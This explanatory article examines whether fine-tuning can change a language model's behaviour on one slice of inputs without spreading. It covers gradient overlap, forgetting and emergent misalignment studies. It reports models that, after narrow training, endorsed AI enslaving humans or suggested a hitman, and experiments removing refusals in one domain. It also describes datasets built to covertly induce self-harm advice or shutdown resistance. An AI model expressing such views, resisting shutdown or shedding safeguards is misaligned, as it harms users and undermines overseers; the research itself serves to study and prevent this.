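# Can a language model's behaviour be changed for one kind of input and left alone elsewhere?

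## What it means to confine a change, and why changes spread

A developer runs an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The assistant answers most medical questions by sending people to a doctor. The developer wants it to give doses, interactions and warning signs directly, but to write code, refuse requests for malware and chat about football as it did before. This is difficult because the assistant has no separate medical part to rework. It uses the same learned numbers to answer questions about ibuprofen and questions about football.

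Those numbers are the weights. A neural network has a very large number of simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight that sets how strongly activity in one affects the other. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, describes how the weights start out random and how training adjusts them bit by bit until the network produces useful outputs. Companies freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so nothing a user types into a chat changes them. A developer can still steer the frozen model by adding instructions or retrieved documents to the text it reads, but putting the new behaviour in the weights requires further training.

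There are two common ways to do that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the example answer. The loss is near zero when the model would almost certainly have written that answer anyway, and large when the answer was unlikely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers often use after the initial training to make a model behave acceptably.

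Developers rarely update a model only once. Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly while keeping what it learned before. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) describes the setting as a sequence of tasks, each one a run of examples from a single source. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the data from earlier tasks are typically unavailable by the time the next task arrives. People learn this way well enough, but according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), artificial networks almost completely lack the ability. The medical request is about the smallest case of continual learning, with one update and a very long list of things to keep.

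### The goal, stated exactly

Call the set of inputs on which the developer wants different behaviour the slice, S. Write p_old(y | x) for the probability that the original model gives output y on input x, and p_new(y | x) for the same thing after the update. The developer then wants two things at once:

- for x in S, p_new puts most of its probability on answers of the new kind;
- for x outside S, KL( p_old(· | x) ‖ p_new(· | x) ) ≈ 0.

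KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, then average those logarithms, weighting each by the old probability:

KL( p_old ‖ p_new ) = Σ p_old(y | x) · log [ p_old(y | x) / p_new(y | x) ], summed over all outputs y.

The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. For language models, researchers usually compute it on the next piece of text at each position and average over positions.

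*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a good reason to measure change by KL divergence from the untouched model rather than by the loss on ordinary text. The untouched model is not at the minimum of the ordinary prediction loss, so an update can raise or lower that loss, and neither result measures how much the model has changed. The KL divergence is at its minimum, exactly zero, when nothing has changed. It also needs no correct answers, only the two models and some inputs.

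Researchers on model editing, who try to correct single facts in a trained model, arrived at nearly the same goal. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister. A good edit has reliability, meaning that the model now answers "Boris Johnson" to the question used in the edit. It has generality if the model gives the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and locality if the answer to a question about Lionel Messi's football team doesn't change. The paper measures locality as the average KL divergence between the old and the new model on randomly sampled unrelated inputs. A slice such as "medical questions" is far wider than one fact and its paraphrases, and it is harder to decide what belongs in it (is a question about a dog's tablets medical?), but a change must still apply throughout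 the slice and leave behaviour outside it alone.

A KL divergence near zero can still hide a substantial change in behaviour. Suppose that an output can show only the new behaviour or the old, and that outside the slice the rate of the new behaviour rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. The rate has more than doubled, but the KL divergence is only about 0.012 (in natural-log units). Averaging across inputs can hide even larger changes, because a severe change on one kind of input in a thousand barely moves the mean if the rest are unaffected. The measure also counts harmless rewording as change. A developer therefore also needs to count how often the behaviour occurs, both inside the slice and outside it.

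### Three ways to miss it

Suppose the developer tests the assistant after training. It gives direct medical answers, as intended, but it now also gives confident instructions for rewiring a fuse box, where it used to recommend an electrician. This is leakage, where the newly trained behaviour, or a broader version of it, appears on inputs outside the slice. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only on a narrow set of harmful examples becomes harmful across many unrelated subjects.

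Forgetting is the loss of abilities or behaviours that the model had before the update. The assistant might be as cautious about fuse boxes as ever and yet write worse code. For a sequence of tasks Singh and colleagues define the forgetting on task i as the best accuracy that the model ever had on it, minus its accuracy after the last task:

F_i = max over t of a(i,t) − a(i,T),

where a(i,t) is the accuracy on task i after training on task t, and T is the last task. Note that this is a subtraction of scores on a test that somebody already has. An ability without a test can vanish without any effect on F.

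The third failure is that the change doesn't reach the whole slice. The assistant gives doses when a question looks like the training examples, but falls back on "please see a doctor" when a parent uses slang to ask about a feverish toddler. Guarding against leakage can cause this failure. Mitchell and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a single correction tends to overfit, which harms both locality and generality. Training on the correction together with the original training data kept unrelated answers steadier, but the correction still failed to carry over to rephrased questions. A method that changes hardly anything can therefore score very well on tests of whether other behaviour stayed the same.

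KL divergence cannot separate leakage from forgetting, because both change the probabilities. Behavioural scores can also confuse the two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which sets out a benchmark for emergent misalignment, cites work in which the usual scores changed substantially when different judges or thresholds were applied to the same outputs. In that work, the scores also did not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. A model that has become incoherent produces some alarming sentences without having learned anything harmful. The benchmark therefore pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reports capability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment. A similar control seems right for any experiment on confined changes. A second model trained on innocuous data from the same slice would show how much of the spread comes from training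 itself.

Forgetting has the longer history. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen reported training a network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it got them all right, then training it on the facts involving two. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in other networks and tasks in 1990. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), French credits the two papers with bringing the problem to researchers' attention.

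"Catastrophic" here means large and sudden, but not always irreversible. French describes experiments in which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost. Often, a network with no correct answers left could recover them very quickly. Later work found deeper losses too. If the developer's medical assistant gets worse at coding, the training may have destroyed the ability or only covered it up, and testing the model's answers alone does not show which.

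In early work, McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic forgetting disappeared when a network was first trained on a random sample of a subject with a lot of regular structure, because new examples then tend to resemble old ones and disturb them less. This is a reason for optimism about language models, since language is such a subject and their first training uses such a sample, on an enormous scale. But according to an article in the magazine Transformer, catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in toy networks. The early result comes from small networks and the article gives no measurements, so neither settles how much a large model forgets in practice.

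### Why a change spreads

McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff attribute the spread of changes to the network's single set of shared weights. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise, or respond sensibly to inputs it was not trained on. The link between spread and generalisation can be written in one line of calculus.

For an example x (a prompt with its answer), let g(x) be the gradient of the loss: a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which the loss on x would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training on x moves every weight a little against its entry. With a step size η, the weights θ become

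θ − η g(x).

Now take some other example, x', which played no part in the training. Its loss depends on the same weights, so it changes too. For a small step, the change is each weight's movement times the sensitivity of the loss on x' to that weight, added up over all the weights:

change in loss on x' ≈ −η g(x) · g(x').

The dot stands for the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the product is positive, training on x also lowers the loss on x', which Riemer and colleagues call transfer. If it is negative, training on x raises the loss on x', which they call interference. The formula is symmetrical, so to this approximation training on x' would change the loss on x by the same amount. The step leaves the loss on x' unchanged only when the product is zero, meaning the two gradients are orthogonal (at right angles).

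All three failures follow from this expression. Let x be a medical training example and let x' be the fuse-box question paired with an answer in the new, direct style. If the gradients overlap positively, that answer becomes more likely, which is leakage. If x' is instead a coding request paired with good code, a negative overlap makes that code less likely, which is forgetting. If x' is the toddler question paired with the answer the developer wanted, an overlap near zero means that training barely changes how likely that answer is. Confining a change requires a large positive overlap throughout the slice and none outside it. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce this, because the loss on the medical examples contains no term for any other example.

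In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the approximation to trace a model's predictions back to individual training examples. They tested it on a network of 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 random test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at single training steps had a correlation of 0.978. The formula as written holds for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's movement, so the formula needs adjusting for them, but the first-order reasoning still holds as long as the steps are small.

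If overlap is the cause, one remedy is to remove from each update any component along the gradients of the things to be kept. Singh and colleagues prove that this removes first-order forgetting on every task whose gradient the developer has stored, leaving only terms of order η². The guarantee doesn't cover anything else, and each stored gradient is as large as the model. The method can also impair new learning. In one of their tests, a small network learned five digit-recognition tasks in turn. The strict version of the method (orthogonal gradient descent, which other researchers devised in 2019) finished with 99.9% on the first task, against 67.4% for plain training, but reached only 42.7% on the fifth, against 91.0%. Its average over the five tasks was 68.0%, against 75.7% for plain training. The network was tiny and made only two passes over the data per task, so the test is weak evidence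 of how large this effect would be in a language model. But it makes sense that the method impairs new learning, because new tasks need some of the same weights as old ones, and removing every shared direction prevents some of the changes they need.

For language models the expression has more parts, since the output is a probability for each of tens of thousands of word pieces. The study of how training on one example moves a model's predictions on others goes by the name of learning dynamics, and Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked it out for fine-tuning. In the version that *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) sets out, the change in the log-probabilities on x' after one step on x is

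η · A(x') · K(x', x) · G(x), plus terms of order η².

G is the gap between the model's current prediction on x and the training target, and supplies the size and direction of the push. K is the gradient overlap again, now a table with an entry for every pair of word pieces. A converts the result into log-probabilities, given what the model already predicts on x'. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that in a digit-reading network, K stays fairly stable during training while G gradually changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports that Ren and Sutherland found support for a looser version in language models, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly constant over fine-tuning.

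If that is right, much of the spread is settled before fine-tuning starts, by which inputs the model already treats as alike. Some evidence from emergent misalignment supports this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied activations, the internal signals that a prompt sets off in the network. Activations recorded on the test prompts before any narrow training predicted how misaligned the model's answers to those prompts would be afterwards. Training and test prompts whose activations overlapped more also tended to shift in more similar ways. These are correlations, and activations are not gradients, so the results don't prove the overlap account.

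### A two-parameter illustration

The following case is invented, and small enough to work by hand. A model either shows some behaviour or does not, and the probability that it does depends on a score, the logit:

logit = −4 + a + b·m.

Here m is 1 for medical inputs and 0 for all others, and training can change only the weights a and b. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so a logit of 0 means 50%. Both weights start at zero, which gives a logit of −4 and a probability of 1.8% for every input. The weight a represents what all inputs share, while b affects only medical inputs, so training could confine the change perfectly by changing only b.

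Suppose we now train only on medical examples that show the behaviour. On these examples, raising either a or b by one raises the logit by one, so their gradients are equal and they increase by the same amount at each step. With η = 0.1, the first step raises each weight by 0.098, the medical logit by 0.196, and the logit on all other inputs by 0.098. By the overlap formula, the loss on keeping the old behaviour for a non-medical input should rise by 0.0018; the exact increase is 0.0019. When the medical logit reaches +4, a and b are both 4.

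| | a | b | Size of weight change | Rate on medical inputs | Rate on all others | KL divergence on all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Trained on medical examples only | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 98.2% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Confined solution | 0 | 8 | 8 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0 |

The training has succeeded on the slice, but half of all other answers now show the behaviour too. The last row of the table is the confined solution the developer asked for. It fits the medical examples exactly as well as the row above, so the training loss is the same for both, but it lies further from the starting point. The size of the change, or norm, is the square root of a² + b², which is 8 for the confined solution and 5.7 for the other. Any pair with a + b = 8 would fit the data. Gradient descent from zero lands on the nearest such pair, which splits the change equally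 between the shared weight and the medical one.

How far a change spreads depends on how strongly the network marks the slice. Let m be 3 for medical inputs instead of 1. The gradient on b is then three times that on a, training stops at a = 0.8 and b = 2.4, and the rate on other inputs reaches only 3.9%. The confined solution has a norm of 2.7, only slightly larger than the 2.5 of the solution that training finds. So the toy case does not imply that narrow training always spreads badly. The spread is worst when the slice's own feature is weak compared with what all inputs share.

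Even a perfect solution has trouble at the borders of the slice. With the original numbers, if the network marks a veterinary question as half medical (m = 0.5), then a = 0 and b = 8 give a logit of 0, and the assistant shows the new behaviour on half of such questions. After the ordinary training, with a = b = 4, it does so on 88% of them.

Real networks are more complicated than the toy case. A language model has billions of weights, none of them labelled "medical", and the features that separate one kind of input from another are products of those weights and can move during training. Optimisers other than plain gradient descent need not land on the nearest solution, and a developer may train only a small added set of weights, as low-rank adapters do, or mix in old examples to hold *a* down. Whether the pattern carries over has to be tested by experiment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard,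 Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update, gives the toy case some support. It describes training a model to give bad medical advice while penalising KL divergence from the original model in other domains. The solutions that stayed confined typically needed a larger norm than the ones that spread. They also fitted the medical data less well, whereas the two solutions in the toy case fit equally well. Researchers don't yet agree on the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says it is still an open question why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly, partly because researchers have tested their rival explanations on different models and training setups.

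## Controlled experiments in which narrow training spread

To test for spread, researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow dataset, then give it unrelated prompts and count how often it misbehaves. They compare that count with those for the original model, which may already misbehave occasionally, and for a control model trained on prompts like those in the narrow dataset but with harmless answers. Because the answers to the test prompts are free text, nearly all of these studies use another language model to decide which ones count as bad.

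### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 synthetic requests for programming help and removed all mention of security from the requests. Every answer contained only code, with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also gives everyone on the machine permission to change the copy.

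The training worked as intended on coding tasks. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time on a separate set of these tasks.

The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions, none about code. They asked what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to dinner, how to make money quickly, and what to do about boredom or an unwanted husband. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband and said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. In weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, it was much lower, and in some it was close to zero.

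Three controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code alone isn't responsible. The misalignment also did not appear in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. A third group, given "jailbreak" training, learned to comply with harmful requests but showed no broad malice towards users with innocent questions. The original insecure-code models, by contrast, typically went on refusing openly harmful requests.

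Betley and colleagues infer from the second control that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee for Nature more cautiously suggests that a stated educational purpose may be a strong, harmless cue that overrides whatever the model would otherwise have generalised. Both readings fit the result. Either way, training on the same 6,000 pieces of code may or may not change the model's behaviour elsewhere, depending on the words around the code.

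A further test ruled out the popular explanation that the effect depends on the training that turns a raw text predictor into a polite assistant. The team fine-tuned a raw model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same data. The model answered every question with code, so they rewrote the test questions as parts of a small web application. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. The figures are uncertain, though, because in this setting an answer can be both an insecure line of code and a sinister remark.

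Could a developer stop training early, after the model has learned the task and before the spread begins? Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code first diverged on the coding task, and only after about 40 steps on the misalignment measures. But both the coding behaviour and the misalignment then kept growing, so stopping at step 40 would give up part of the intended change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a tighter link. When training updated the whole model, the spread from one domain to another rose with the learning of the narrow behaviour along a nearly straight line,

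Φ⁻¹(rate outside the slice) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside it),

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. For any given pair of domains the slope β was about the same across model families, model sizes, common training settings and penalties on large changes. So in those experiments, a developer who adjusted the settings to get less spread also got less of the behaviour they wanted.

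Misalignment from narrow training spreads to some prompts more than others. Betley and colleagues found more of it when they asked for answers in the form of Python code, even from models that had seemed fine on the plain questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the subject of a prompt from the task it sets, such as giving advice or tutoring. Misalignment carried over well to new subjects when the task stayed the same, but fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. This is a problem for the developer of the medical assistant, who wants to confine the change to one subject. These results suggest that the fuse-box question is more likely to be affected than a request to summarise a medical article, because it asks for practical advice, as the medical training questions do.

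### Whether researchers could have predicted it

Before releasing the first version of the paper in February 2025, the team surveyed other researchers about its results. According to the team's description, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results. The list mixed the real results with plausible invented ones, so respondents could not tell which were real. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no earlier theory that predicted the effect. *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, an account from inside the team, attributes the discovery to a good deal of luck.

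Evans calls it "a little survey", and it deserves little weight as a measurement, but it does guard against hindsight, the main danger in asking people whether a famous result was obvious. In a more recent, quantitative test, reported in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning researchers 64 datasets of varying obscurity and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have scored 50%. A leading language model reached 86% on the same datasets. At least for datasets like these, having a person read through the training data is therefore a poor safeguard, and having a strong model read it is a better one.

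### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), gives the most detailed account so far of what the fine-tuning changed inside the model. The team presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The researchers first reproduced the effect with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and personal finance, they generated 6,000 user questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but stayed aligned after training on correct ones. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data. The researchers used a stricter grader than the insecure-code study did, and they checked by hand a sample of high-scoring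 answers from each model they called misaligned.

To look inside, they used a sparse autoencoder. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of activations, h, for every word piece. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly all of the z's equal to zero.

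Each direction d is a feature, and its z measures how active the feature is. Researchers work out what a feature represents by finding the texts on which it is most active. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text, and got 2.1 million features.

They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad-advice training, and averaged each feature's activity over the prompts. They kept the 1,000 features that rose most. A rise is only a correlation, so they also intervened, by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations at every word piece:

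h → h + α·d.

This is called steering. Steering the original model with a positive α tests whether the feature can produce misalignment, and steering a misaligned model with a negative α tests whether removing the feature reduces misalignment. The team limited the strength of each intervention so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and found the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

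The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. The change in the feature's activity also separated misaligned from aligned models without error among the models they examined. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

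The proposed mechanism is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice about cars strengthens a malicious character, because doing so makes that advice more likely and lowers the training loss. The same character also shapes the model's answers about marriage and world government. In the two-parameter illustration, the character would be the shared weight *a*. Training raises *a* because it helps on the slice, and *a* then affects everything else. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans hypothesises that training rewards malice in one domain and applies no pressure to stay aligned in the others, which is compatible with this mechanism.

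Reinforcement learning gives some independent evidence that narrow training brings out a pattern of behaviour already present in the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers might carry traces of the malicious model that wrote them. A reward is only one number per answer, which seems too little information to teach a whole pattern of behaviour. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers in a single domain, and it became misaligned in many of their tests. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

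Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared four such models before and after misalignment training. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate to as high as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to their starting rate. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

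The steering results are good evidence that these directions can cause and suppress misalignment, but weaker evidence that one persona explains all of it. Models fine-tuned on different datasets had different sets of active features and misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature matched the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. For example, steering towards the toxic persona increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors. Wang and colleagues also point out that they knew which behaviour they were looking for, which makes the search much easier than it would be for a developer who didn't. They removed most of the visible misalignment by retraining on 120 correct examples, but later work found that such retraining can leave misalignment that comes back with the right cue, as can training on the educational version of the insecure code.

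### Removing refusals in one domain

In the insecure-code study nobody wanted the change on the slice for its own sake. The next case is closer to what developers ask for. A company that sells a tool for security professionals, for instance, may want the model to stop refusing questions about cybersecurity and go on refusing everything else that it refuses now. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, a short paper for the ACL conference, removed refusals in one domain at a time from two small open models and measured refusals in seven domains. The 2025 preprint by Mushtaq and colleagues gives these rates, in per cent:

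| Domain tested | Mistral 7B, before | After cybersecurity change | After safety change | Qwen 7B, before | After cybersecurity change | After safety change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
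| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

The cybersecurity change had almost its full intended effect and stayed fairly well confined. In Mistral, its only large side effect was a 30-point drop in safety refusals. In Qwen, the largest side effect was about 10 points, on sensitive content. The safety change was much less confined. In both models, it left fewer refusals in cybersecurity, which it did not target, than in safety itself. In Mistral, it also more than halved refusals on bias, privacy and medical or legal questions.

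Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.1 points. The researchers had picked stopping points that kept the drop small on part of that exam, so this figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. Still, the result shows how much the effects of narrow training can spread while scores on an ordinary capability test barely change.

The change to safety spread much more than the change to cybersecurity, perhaps partly because "safety" is a vague category. The researchers also compared the domains inside Mistral before any change. The direction in its activations that represented cybersecurity overlapped mostly with safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other domains. This matches the pattern of spread, but it is weak evidence at best because there were only two changes to compare.

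The critical referee of the insecure-code paper argued in the *Peer Review File* that its result was unsurprising, because earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations that governs refusals of every kind. Training on a narrow dataset could weaken that direction and so weaken all refusals. This is a persuasive explanation of the refusal experiment. It fits the insecure-code result less well, because those models mostly kept refusing harmful requests while they gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

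### Spread from harmless data

In the experiments described so far, the training data were harmful or removed a safeguard. If only harmful data caused changes in behaviour to spread, a developer with a clean dataset could ignore the problem.

In an intermediate case, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences without the instruction. The data contain only numbers, though 666 and 911 appear often. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when the test question imitated the layout of the training prompts. Models trained on number sequences from an ordinary or a helpful assistant showed almost no misalignment.

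In December 2025 Betley and other colleagues published a study of what they call weird generalisation, in which neither the training data nor its source was malicious. In its main example, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on outdated names for birds took on the character of someone living in the nineteenth century. The new answers weren't malicious either, but a developer who wanted only the old names for a birdwatching app would have a serious case of leakage if the model also got the date wrong by a century or more. The persona account can explain this result as easily as the malicious ones, since Victorian naturalists also appear as characters in the original training text.

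Ye and colleagues then searched automatically for such datasets. They wanted data that read like ordinary fine-tuning material but raised the rate of some unrelated behaviour that a reader would not guess. Their search produced 6,575 datasets, each with only about 150 prompts and answers, for eight target behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. The search used a very small model, with 1.7 billion weights, but many of the datasets also worked on larger models and on models from other families. The bar for success was low, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour rose above the margin of error around its original rate and at least three test answers showed it. The collection shows that harmless-looking data can shift unrelated behaviour in many ways, though some of the shifts may be small.

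### Small effects, broken answers and disagreeing judges

The 20% and 50% figures come from two OpenAI models. According to the critical referee, misalignment dropped considerably on 48 other questions the team had fixed in advance, to around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. *Finding Emergent Misalignment* also reports a much stronger signal in GPT-4o than in the best open model the team had tried.

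*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* has the widest comparison. Its team trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, with 3,202 test items in all, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A behaviour that rises from 50% to 70% of answers has Δ = 0.4, and one that rises from 0% to 20% has Δ = 0.2. Average Δ across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest of the eight models, but newer models did not consistently do better. The team suggests that Qwen3.8-27B's Δ may be low because its unusual architecture limited the effect of the small set of added weights they trained.

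Model size didn't predict how much the effects of narrow training spread in this comparison. Betley and colleagues had found more spread in stronger models, and they cite another team that found it increased with size in most model families, so the question remains open.

Training on the insecure-code data had little effect here. Misalignment on Betley's original eight questions averaged 0.00 across the eight models. But the same models became more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18), a change that showed up only on a broader test. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so a repeat could shift any of these numbers.

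Some of the apparent misalignment may be more general damage to the model. Coherence fell in all eight models, by more than 26 percentage points in the worst case. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that insecure-code training weakens the model's controls over what it says, and points to the loss of coherence in the original paper's results. The coherence filter in the main studies partly addresses this by excluding nonsense, but it can't exclude fluent answers that a damaged model gives because it has lost some of its restraint. The persona evidence favours a more specific change than general damage, because steering could cause or suppress misalignment while most answers stayed coherent.

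In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers in several ways to measure how much the judge matters, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but peculiar datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and the other of scatological material, and found misalignment in 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers. A rate of a few per cent after harmful training may therefore reflect little more than odd data and a strict judge. The 20% rate for GPT-4o is much harder to explain this way, since the original model's rate was 0% and the secure-code control showed nothing similar. However, the team that tested GPT-4o sampled its answers at a setting that allows less likely responses, and the referee asked how far the rate would drop at a more conservative setting.

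### How often ordinary updates spread

These experiments show that the effects of narrow training can spread, sometimes a long way, whether the data is harmful or harmless. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in developers' routine updates, because researchers chose the datasets for their effects. The insecure-code researchers came across a striking case and followed it up. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that worked and kept those, so their 6,575 successes can't be used to calculate a meaningful success rate.

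The experiments also mix in less ordinary data than most developers would. The critical referee thought it unlikely that anyone would train a product only on insecure code, and expected real datasets to contain a small share of bad examples by accident. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a similar argument by Minder and colleagues, that training on narrow data alone does not realistically represent full training and that researchers should add ordinary data. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach three quarters. When they trained on material written by people instead of by a model, they found broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned before the training.

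*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes matched controls for 12 of its 13 datasets. These controls are the closest thing to a sample of routine updates, and they showed almost no increase in misalignment. That is reassuring for the medical assistant, provided its training answers are sound. But the tests covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, and a model that had begun answering as if it were in the nineteenth century could have passed them all. To estimate how often the effects of ordinary updates spread, researchers would have to choose many updates before knowing their results and test each for far more than misalignment.

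## An experiment that forced the change to stay narrow

Most of the studies described so far trained a model on narrow data and measured how far the effects spread. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a study led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, tried to stop the spread. It aimed to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. No developer wants such a model, but bad advice is easy to count, and the developer of the medical assistant faces a problem of the same form.

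GPT-4o wrote the training data: medical questions on 12 topics, each with a good answer and a bad one. The team prompted it to make the bad answers subtle, plausible and narrow. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of bad advice from ten of the topics, then tested it on new medical questions from those ten topics and from the other two. Results were similar for both groups. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but the change also spread beyond medicine, with misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

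### Simpler remedies

The team could not confine the bad advice to medicine by adding sound advice on other subjects, such as money or cars, to the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up just one sixth of the data. With smaller shares, it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the general one effectively. To bring misaligned answers to general questions down to zero, the team had to dilute the bad advice to a ratio of 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad advice on fewer than 5% of medical questions.

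Stopping the training early doesn't seem to work for medical advice either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of their models during training and looked for one that had learned its task but was not yet broadly misaligned. For insecure code, stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs that ended in it, while keeping at least 90% of the coding behaviour. But all 12 open models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no saved copy kept 90% of the task without misalignment. However, many of their test questions concern safety and harm, which overlap with the medical training data, so some of what they count as spread may be close to the behaviour they trained.

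### Penalising change outside the slice

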